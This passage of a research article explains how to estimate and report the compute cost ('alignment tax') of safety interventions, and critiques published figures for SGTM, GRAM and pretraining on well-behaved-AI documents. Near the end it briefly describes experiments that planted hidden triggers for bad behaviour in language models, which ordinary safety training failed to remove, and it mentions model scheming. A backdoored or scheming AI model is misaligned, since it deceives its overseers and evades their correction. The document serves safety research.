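Suppose a pair of training runs costs $10,000 and an additional question costs $1 to write, check and put to every model. The variance of the gap is 0.98 / n + 1,000 / N, for n pairs of runs and N questions. It is smallest for a given budget when spending follows the square roots of variance times price:

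spending on runs ÷ spending on questions = √(0.98 × 10,000) / √(1,000 × 1) ≈ 3.1

With $100,000, that means about $76,000 for runs and $24,000 for questions. The table compares ways of spending the money, assuming the slope is known.

| Pairs of runs | Questions | Standard error of the gap (points) | 95% interval: multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 0.42 | 1.45 |
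| 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 2.6 |

The exact split makes little difference as long as you don't neglect either source of error. Putting nearly everything into training, as in the last row, is a mistake, and an easy one to make when a benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

Retraining the ladder's smaller models draws on the same budget as full-size runs, but it is cheap. In the worked example, the four smaller models together use 46% of the compute of the largest, so training them all again would cost about $2,300 and cut the slope's error by roughly 30%. With eight pairs and 20,000 questions, this improves the estimate of the multiple more than spending the same amount on full-size runs. If the benchmark difference turned out to be close to zero, a more precise slope would add almost nothing to the estimate, but it would still help in testing the multiple against a limit.

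### Using a pilot

The formula needs a value for σ, so a developer without one has to run a pilot. The pilot should use the same measure as the main experiment. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the six error rates fell within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points. A developer who piloted only on the first measure would have concluded that one run was enough.

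Six runs also give a poor estimate of σ, and the formula squares σ, which magnifies the error. For one comparison of error rates between accents, Ginjala and colleagues calculate that each configuration needs 94 runs. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from six runs is 0.62 to 2.5 times the estimate, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about 37 to 560 runs. They say their figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they interpret 94 as "more than anyone will train". When they roughly doubled the training data, the requirement for another comparison fell from five runs to one, and they advise against using a count from a different setting.

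One precaution is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for the variance. This multiplies the number of runs by 2.4 after a pilot with three runs of each recipe, and by 1.4 after a pilot with ten.

The developer should base Δ on the limit and a cost it considers plausible, rather than on the gap measured in a pilot. The gap in a small pilot is mostly noise, and if chance exaggerated it, a developer that relied on it would plan too few runs. The pilot runs can count towards the final result if the developer uses only their spread to set the number of runs and doesn't look at the gap.

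### Extrapolating to full scale

A multiple measured at one size may not hold at another. If the baseline and treated recipes both follow power laws with no floor, or with the same floor, the logarithm of the multiple is linear in the logarithm of compute. The developer can fit that line to pairs of runs at several sizes and extrapolate to other sizes.

Take four pairs, at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations. Suppose each gives the log multiple with a standard error of 0.015, which is about what validation loss provides. With x for the logarithm of compute,

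standard error at x = 0.015 × √(1/4 + (x − 20.5)² / 5)

At 10²⁵ operations the standard error is 0.031, so the predicted multiple is uncertain by a factor of 1.15 either way. This assumes the developer knows the noise level. If it must estimate the noise level from the scatter of the four points, only two degrees of freedom remain, so the t multiplier is 4.3 and the factor rises to 1.36. With benchmark scores as noisy as those in the worked example, the factor would be about 14 even if the developer knew the noise level.

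Repeating all four pairs would lower the 1.36 to 1.13. Adding a fifth pair at 10²³ FLOP would lower it to 1.16 and use nine times as much compute as the first four together. However, the fifth pair could also help show whether the line bends, which repeats at small sizes can't do.

If the developer assumed that the multiple is constant, they could average the four values, which would reduce the factor to 1.03. But fitted exponents that look the same don't guarantee a constant multiple. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds exponents of about 0.05 for both Muon and AdamW, the standard training algorithm. It reports that Muon reached a given loss with 1.55 times less compute, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. This estimate is precise within the range of the runs, but exponents of 0.050 and 0.051 would both round to 0.05, and with them the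 multiple would change by 15% over a thousandfold increase in compute.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Muon's advantage is constant. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other algorithms, tuning each separately. The speedup (compute ratio) of the best algorithms fell from 1.4 in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. A straight line through those two figures on logarithmic axes would reach 1 at about 3 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' fit to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

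In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues found that the speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for each size. With incorrect adjustments, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. They suspect that differences in tuning explain most of the conflicting results.

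Xin's experiment supports this on a much smaller scale. At the smallest size, the newer form of weight decay appeared to save a factor of 1.52 in compute with shared settings, but only 1.03 with both methods tuned. That difference is far too large to be chance. Across three sizes, the advantage shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte with shared settings, but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 with tuning. The growth may not be real, because it is only about two standard errors if the noise is the same at every size, and the larger two sizes had one seed each.

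More seeds would have narrowed the interval around 1.52 without revealing this problem. A developer testing an alignment intervention runs the opposite risk, because it has probably tuned its baseline for months and will try the intervention with the baseline's settings. Some of the measured tax may then come from poorer tuning, and if the settings suit the recipe with the intervention less well at larger sizes, the tax will seem to grow with scale. Part of the run budget should go to tuning that recipe, at two sizes if possible.

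The harm from a change can also shrink as models grow. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a constraint that forces groups of 32 rows in a weight matrix to be at right angles to each other. Compared with constraining only the length of each row, it raised the loss by 0.0052 nats in a model with 360 million parameters, 0.0019 at 1.3 billion and 0.0008 at 3.1 billion. Going by how fast loss fell between their models, these increases correspond to compute multiples of about 1.05 at the smallest size and less than 1.01 at the largest. A developer that tested only the smallest model and assumed a constant multiple would have overestimated the harm at larger sizes.

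### Replication rules in training contests

Few pretraining papers include repeated runs, but contests have had to require them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. According to the rules in a 2025 copy of *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, a new record must come with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that its mean loss is at most 3.28. This is effectively a non-inferiority test, since participants compete on speed and only have to show that the loss is no worse than a fixed limit.

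The blogger djdumpling, who set a record with two classmates, describes the usual procedure. The three ran each idea once, discarded about a third of the ideas on that basis, and ran each of the rest about eight times. The standard deviation of the loss between runs was about 0.0014 nats. At that noise level, the mean loss over ten runs has to be about 0.0012 nats below the limit to pass.

Their results show that ten runs can detect the effect of cutting the existing recipe's training by about 2%. The cut raised its mean loss from 3.2794 to 3.2832, a difference of about seven standard errors. With the same cut, their new recipe reached 3.2787, only about 1.3 standard errors below the old recipe's original loss. The post gives p ≈ 0.0014 for this improvement, but that value fits a test against the limit of 3.28, so it is not evidence that the new recipe has a lower loss than the old one. The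 record is still sound, because the new recipe was clearly faster and only had to stay under the limit.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest for very small models, has a harder test. The FAQ page *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* states that a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and that entrants must show this at p < 0.01 using several independent runs. A model whose true improvement was exactly 0.005 nats would pass about one time in a hundred, so entrants need a gain well above 0.005, or many runs if the gain is only slightly above it. The rule doesn't apply to changes that only speed up training.

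### Stopping when the result looks good

The run-count formula assumes that the developer fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice it's natural to train a few, look at the result, and train more if it is unclear. Each look is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. If an intervention has no effect, a developer who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result will report an effect about 14% of the time. With ten looks the figure is 19%.

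Repeated testing also raises the false-pass rate when the developer tests against a limit. Suppose the true multiple is exactly at the limit, and the developer keeps adding runs until the non-inferiority test passes. If the developer checks the results up to five times, a test that should pass 5% of the time passes about 13% of the time. Stopping early also biases the estimate, because the developer stops when chance has made the multiple look better than it is.

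Choosing the best of several finished runs is worse. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which in the worked example is 0.8 points, nearly the whole gap. Speedrunners call this seed hacking, and automated research makes it easier to do by accident. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and lowered the number of training steps needed from 2,990 to 2,930. Records in that contest must also pass a statistical check at p < 0.01. If the agents had tested 1,000 variants whose true performance was exactly at the limit, about ten would have passed by chance.

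A developer can look at the results several times if it plans the looks in advance. With five equally spaced looks, requiring p < 0.016 at each one keeps the overall error rate at 5%. It can also plan to stop once the interval is narrow enough, wherever it is centred, because the spread of the runs carries almost no information about which recipe is ahead. For an intervention that came out of a long search, the safest course is to fix the recipe and then test it on new runs. Xin did this, retraining both methods with four seeds at the settings the search had picked.

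## Checking a reported alignment tax

Few safety interventions have a published figure for the extra training compute they require. The pretraining methods of Shilov and colleagues and of Roland and colleagues are two that do. Both methods let a developer remove dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from a finished model, but they don't target scheming, which a model could still do without that knowledge.

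Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), reserves a small part of the network's parameters for a dangerous subject and stops text labelled as being about that subject from changing the rest. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to each layer for every dangerous subject and trains it mainly on text about that subject. The developer can then switch the modules on or off separately for different users.

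### SGTM's 5% penalty

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They averaged the losses over three runs and converted them to compute using four baseline models, the largest of which used 56 times the compute of the smallest. They give the penalty on general knowledge as both 5% and 6%, even within the appendix that calculates it, perhaps because it was about 5.5%.

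Neither the appendix's text nor its chart captions give an interval for either figure, or a standard deviation across the three runs from which a reader could calculate one.

Numbers from elsewhere still allow a rough interval. On the earlier loss curve, with a slope of 0.35 nats per tenfold compute, a 5% penalty raises loss by about 0.008 nats. If the runs varied as much as Sengupta's, the gap between recipes, with three runs of each, would have a standard error of 0.0036 × √(2/3), or 0.003 nats. The 95% interval for the penalty would then run from about 1% to 9%. If the noise were estimated from the six runs alone, the larger t multiplier would make the interval just include zero. The penalty is therefore probably real but small, and it is right at the 5% threshold below which Reflection treats a change as noise.

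The fitted curve has no floor, so it may also pass slightly below the baseline's real loss. Shilov and colleagues could have corrected for this by reading the baseline's compute off the same curve, but the appendix doesn't make clear whether they did. If they didn't, an error of 0.008 nats would produce a 5% penalty by itself. They also used one learning rate for all four sizes. According to the rule Roland and colleagues fitted to their own models, the best learning rate would fall by almost half over that range, so some baselines may be worse than they would have been with a better-tuned rate.

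The choice of test text matters more than any of this. The table shows the penalties for SGTM and for two training-data filters, one that removes only biology articles and one that also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and environment. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Test text | SGTM | Biology removed | Related subjects also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
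| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology (the target) | 99% | 95% | 96% |

"General knowledge" here means articles on culture, geography, history and society. Neither of the two groups of text that the model is supposed to remember includes mathematics, physics or computing, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about the abilities a developer would probably care about most.

The penalty also depends on the comparison model. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is about 14% relative to the model with only biology filtered out, since 0.95 / 1.10 is 0.86. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Its final loss on English was about equal to a filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. Since the filtered model's run was unfinished at that point, the penalty relative to filtering was probably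 above 20%.

### GRAM's intervals

Roland and colleagues report intervals for their compute ratios. Their smallest experiment used models with 26 million parameters and two million short children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. On the other 44 topics, which they call the core data, the compute ratio was 0.938 ± 0.029 for GRAM and 0.961 ± 0.015 for data filtering, or compute multiples of 1.07 and 1.04.

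The margins give 90% intervals from three seeds, so the t multiplier is 2.92 and the standard errors are about 0.010 and 0.005. At the usual 95% level, the margins would be 0.043 and 0.022, and both intervals would still lie below 1.

But Roland and colleagues explain in an appendix that the intervals leave out uncertainty in the baseline. They divide by the average of three baseline runs and treat that average as exact. If the baseline runs varied as much as the GRAM runs, the standard error of GRAM's ratio would rise from 0.010 to 0.014, and a 90% interval would contain the true ratio only about 83% of the time.

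Correcting this would hardly change GRAM's interval. The calculation would estimate the noise from six runs instead of three, which lowers the multiplier from 2.92 to 2.13, but the margin would still be about 0.029. Filtering's margin would grow from 0.015 to about 0.025, because its own runs varied less. Both methods would still show a drop in performance on the core stories.

The baseline error cancels when comparing GRAM with filtering, because both ratios have the same denominator. The ratios differ by 0.023, with a 90% margin of error of about 0.026, so we can't conclude from this experiment either that GRAM has a higher alignment tax than filtering or that their taxes are equal.

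These intervals describe the variation expected from repeating the same experiment with new seeds. Changing the experiment moves the ratio further. When Roland and colleagues gave the four removable topics 20% of the training tokens, up from about 8% if all topics are equally common, the core ratio fell to about 0.88. GRAM also has a setting that controls how often text about a dangerous subject updates the shared part of the network. Moving it from never to always raised the core ratio from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio on the topics GRAM was supposed to remove from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer could therefore report almost any tax between 3% and 11% by choosing how thoroughly to remove the knowledge, so the tax is meaningful only when reported with the benefit at the same setting.

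Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters to see how the ratios change with scale, but they used only one seed each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so there is no uncertainty interval at the sizes closest to real products. At 5 billion, GRAM's performance on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, jumped well above the trend. They attribute the jump to a change in their training code and a setting they had not adjusted to match, and they drew a dotted line to where they think the result should have been. Their explanation may well be right, but with one run nobody can tell how much of the jump was chance.

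Both papers also use loss to measure the alignment tax. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of GRAM because loss measures next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks. It adds that nobody has tested the method at frontier scale.

### Results selected for being significant

A single honest estimate can still mislead if people hear about it only because it was large. Suppose the true gap in the worked example is 0.5 points, a compute multiple of 1.26, and the standard error is 1.41 points as before. A result is significant only if

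observed gap > 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.76 points

compute multiple > 10^(2.76 / 5) ≈ 3.6

Every statistically significant estimate that shows a tax would therefore be at least 3.6, nearly three times the true multiple. The average significant loss would be about 3.4 points, or a multiple of 4.7. Only about 6% of experiments would reach significance, and in one in six of those, the intervention would appear to *improve* the model, with a multiple below 0.28.

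Selection can also bias the reported multiple downward. A team that wants developers to adopt its intervention might publish if the loss is not significant and keep working on the intervention if it is. With a true multiple of 2, about four in five experiments would find no significant loss, and their average gap would correspond to a multiple of 1.6.

A more precise experiment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the earlier $100,000 budget, eight pairs of runs and 20,000 questions gave a standard error of 0.42 points. The smallest significant multiple would then be 1.46, still above the true 1.26. A reader can do this calculation for any report that gives a standard error and a slope. If the reported multiple is only slightly above the smallest one that could have been significant, it is probably too high.

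The remedy is to publish the estimate whatever it turns out to be. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes that researchers register the evaluations, models, sample sizes, stopping rules and equivalence margin before they start. Canale also proposes recording the change in capability with its sign, because alignment training sometimes improves a model. If the intervention in the worked example had no effect, but researchers recorded every apparent improvement as no change, the average gap would be about 0.56 points and the intervention would seem to have a compute multiple of 1.3.

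### Choosing among benchmarks

A developer who tests an intervention on several benchmarks gets several estimates of the alignment tax and can choose which to report. Suppose the intervention has no effect, and the developer tests it on seven benchmarks, each with the worked example's slope and standard error. If the errors are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one benchmark shows a statistically significant change. On average, the worst of the seven results would give a multiple of about 2.4, and the best about 0.4. In practice, the errors are probably correlated because all the scores come from the same two models, and this correlation would narrow the range somewhat.

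Tice and colleagues published scores on all seven benchmarks, so readers can see how much the choice of benchmark matters. They added documents about well-behaved AI throughout training, only during midtraining (roughly the last tenth), or in a short extra stage at the end. All scores are percentages, measured after the same post-training.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Throughout | Midtraining only | Extra stage |
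|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |

For the version with documents throughout, IFEval alone would show no tax, and PIQA alone would show a loss of 11 points. With PIQA's 1,838 questions, that loss is about seven standard errors even without pairing, so the choice of questions can't explain it. At the slope of about 5 that Wang and colleagues' scores imply for PIQA, it would correspond to a compute multiple of over 100. The local rule isn't reliable that far out, but it's hard to believe that 1% of extra documents wasted 99% of the compute. More likely, the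 model learned to answer this kind of question differently or the run was unlucky, so a compute multiple is the wrong summary for such a drop.

Tice and colleagues' summary also describes MMLU performance as largely consistent. Their table supports this for the version with documents throughout, but the two later versions lost 6 points each. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain drops that large.

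They suggest that some of the losses occurred because the creators of the baseline's training data had tuned it on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Any addition to such data would tend to lower those scores. The table supports this. With documents throughout, the average loss was 7 points on those four benchmarks and 1 point on the other three. For the two later versions, it was 3.5 and 2.5 points on the same four, and 1 point or less on the other three.

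The simplest protection is to name one main measure in advance and report the rest alongside it. A developer that wants to look for harm on all seven benchmarks can divide the 5% error rate by seven, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.69. It needs no such correction to claim that the tax is below a limit on *every* benchmark, because every non-inferiority test has to pass. That requirement makes the claim harder to support, since seven independent tests with 80% power each would all pass only 21% of the time.

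### Tuning one recipe more than the other

Wen and colleagues show how much an untuned baseline can distort a comparison. Researchers proposing new training algorithms have often compared them with the standard algorithm run with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made the standard algorithm up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate, a gain at least as large as many published speedups.

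The same error could hide an alignment tax. If an intervention had a true multiple of 1.5, but the developer tuned only the treated recipe and left the baseline half as efficient as it could be, the measured multiple would be 0.75 and the intervention would seem to save compute.

Identical settings aren't necessarily fair either, as Xin's experiment showed. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of training algorithms, recommends comparable tuning budgets instead. For GRAM, Roland and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on baseline models only, then used those settings for every method, reasoning that the main part of the network is the same.

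A detail of their code made a bigger difference. Their software computed each update from several small batches and added up the results. In one version, all the small batches behind an update came from the same kind of text, and in the other they were mixed. In most of the experiments on scale, the baseline used the mixed version and GRAM did not. Roland and colleagues checked the effect at 200 million parameters, with one seed:

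| Recipe | Same kind of text in each update | Mixed text in each update |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These core compute ratios are all measured against the baseline with mixing. Comparing GRAM without mixing to the baseline with mixing gives a tax of 6%. Comparing GRAM and the baseline under the same mixing setting gives 1% either way. Nearly all of the apparent tax came from the code, and running more seeds would not have revealed this.

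Tuning also selects for lucky runs, just as picking the best of several seeds does. If a developer tries 20 settings for the treated recipe, with one run each, luck alone would raise the best score by about 1.3 points in the worked example, so the chosen recipe should be scored on new runs.

Compute also has to be measured in the same unit for both recipes. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a method that needs 20% fewer tokens but makes each step 5% slower.

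### No estimate yet for scheming

A short search of preprints in December 2026 found no intervention against scheming reported with both a compute multiple and an interval, though it may have missed one. The closest candidate was the work of Tice and colleagues, whose questions cover deception and power-seeking. They report the alignment tax only in benchmark points, from one training run per version, and without a baseline ladder to convert the points to compute.

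Canale looked for papers on a broader quantity, the effort needed to bring models of different sizes to a fixed safety target, and found none that measures it directly. Canale's own experiments do have intervals. For example, the compute needed to make a family of text classifiers resist most attacks grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Canale also planted hidden triggers for bad behaviour in language models, which is nearer to scheming. A small amount of training removed the behaviour when the trigger was known, but ordinary safety training failed at four of five model sizes. These results concern how much safety training a model needs, so a developer would still have to measure how much the training reduces capability.

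### What a report should disclose

- The compute multiple, which way round the ratio goes, and whether compute means arithmetic or training time.
- An interval with its confidence level, and a list of the errors it includes. Readers need to know whether the baseline's own variation is among them.
- The number of runs of each recipe at each size, what differed between them, and the result of every run, including failures.
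- The ladder's sizes, token counts and training settings, the formula fitted to it, and the raw scores or losses.
- Every benchmark and type of text tested, with the local slope for each, and which one the researchers chose as the main measure before seeing results.
- How many settings the researchers tried for each recipe, and any difference in code or data handling between the two.
- The largest acceptable multiple, if the report claims that the tax is small, and when the researchers fixed it.
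- How well the intervention worked in the same models that supplied the cost.
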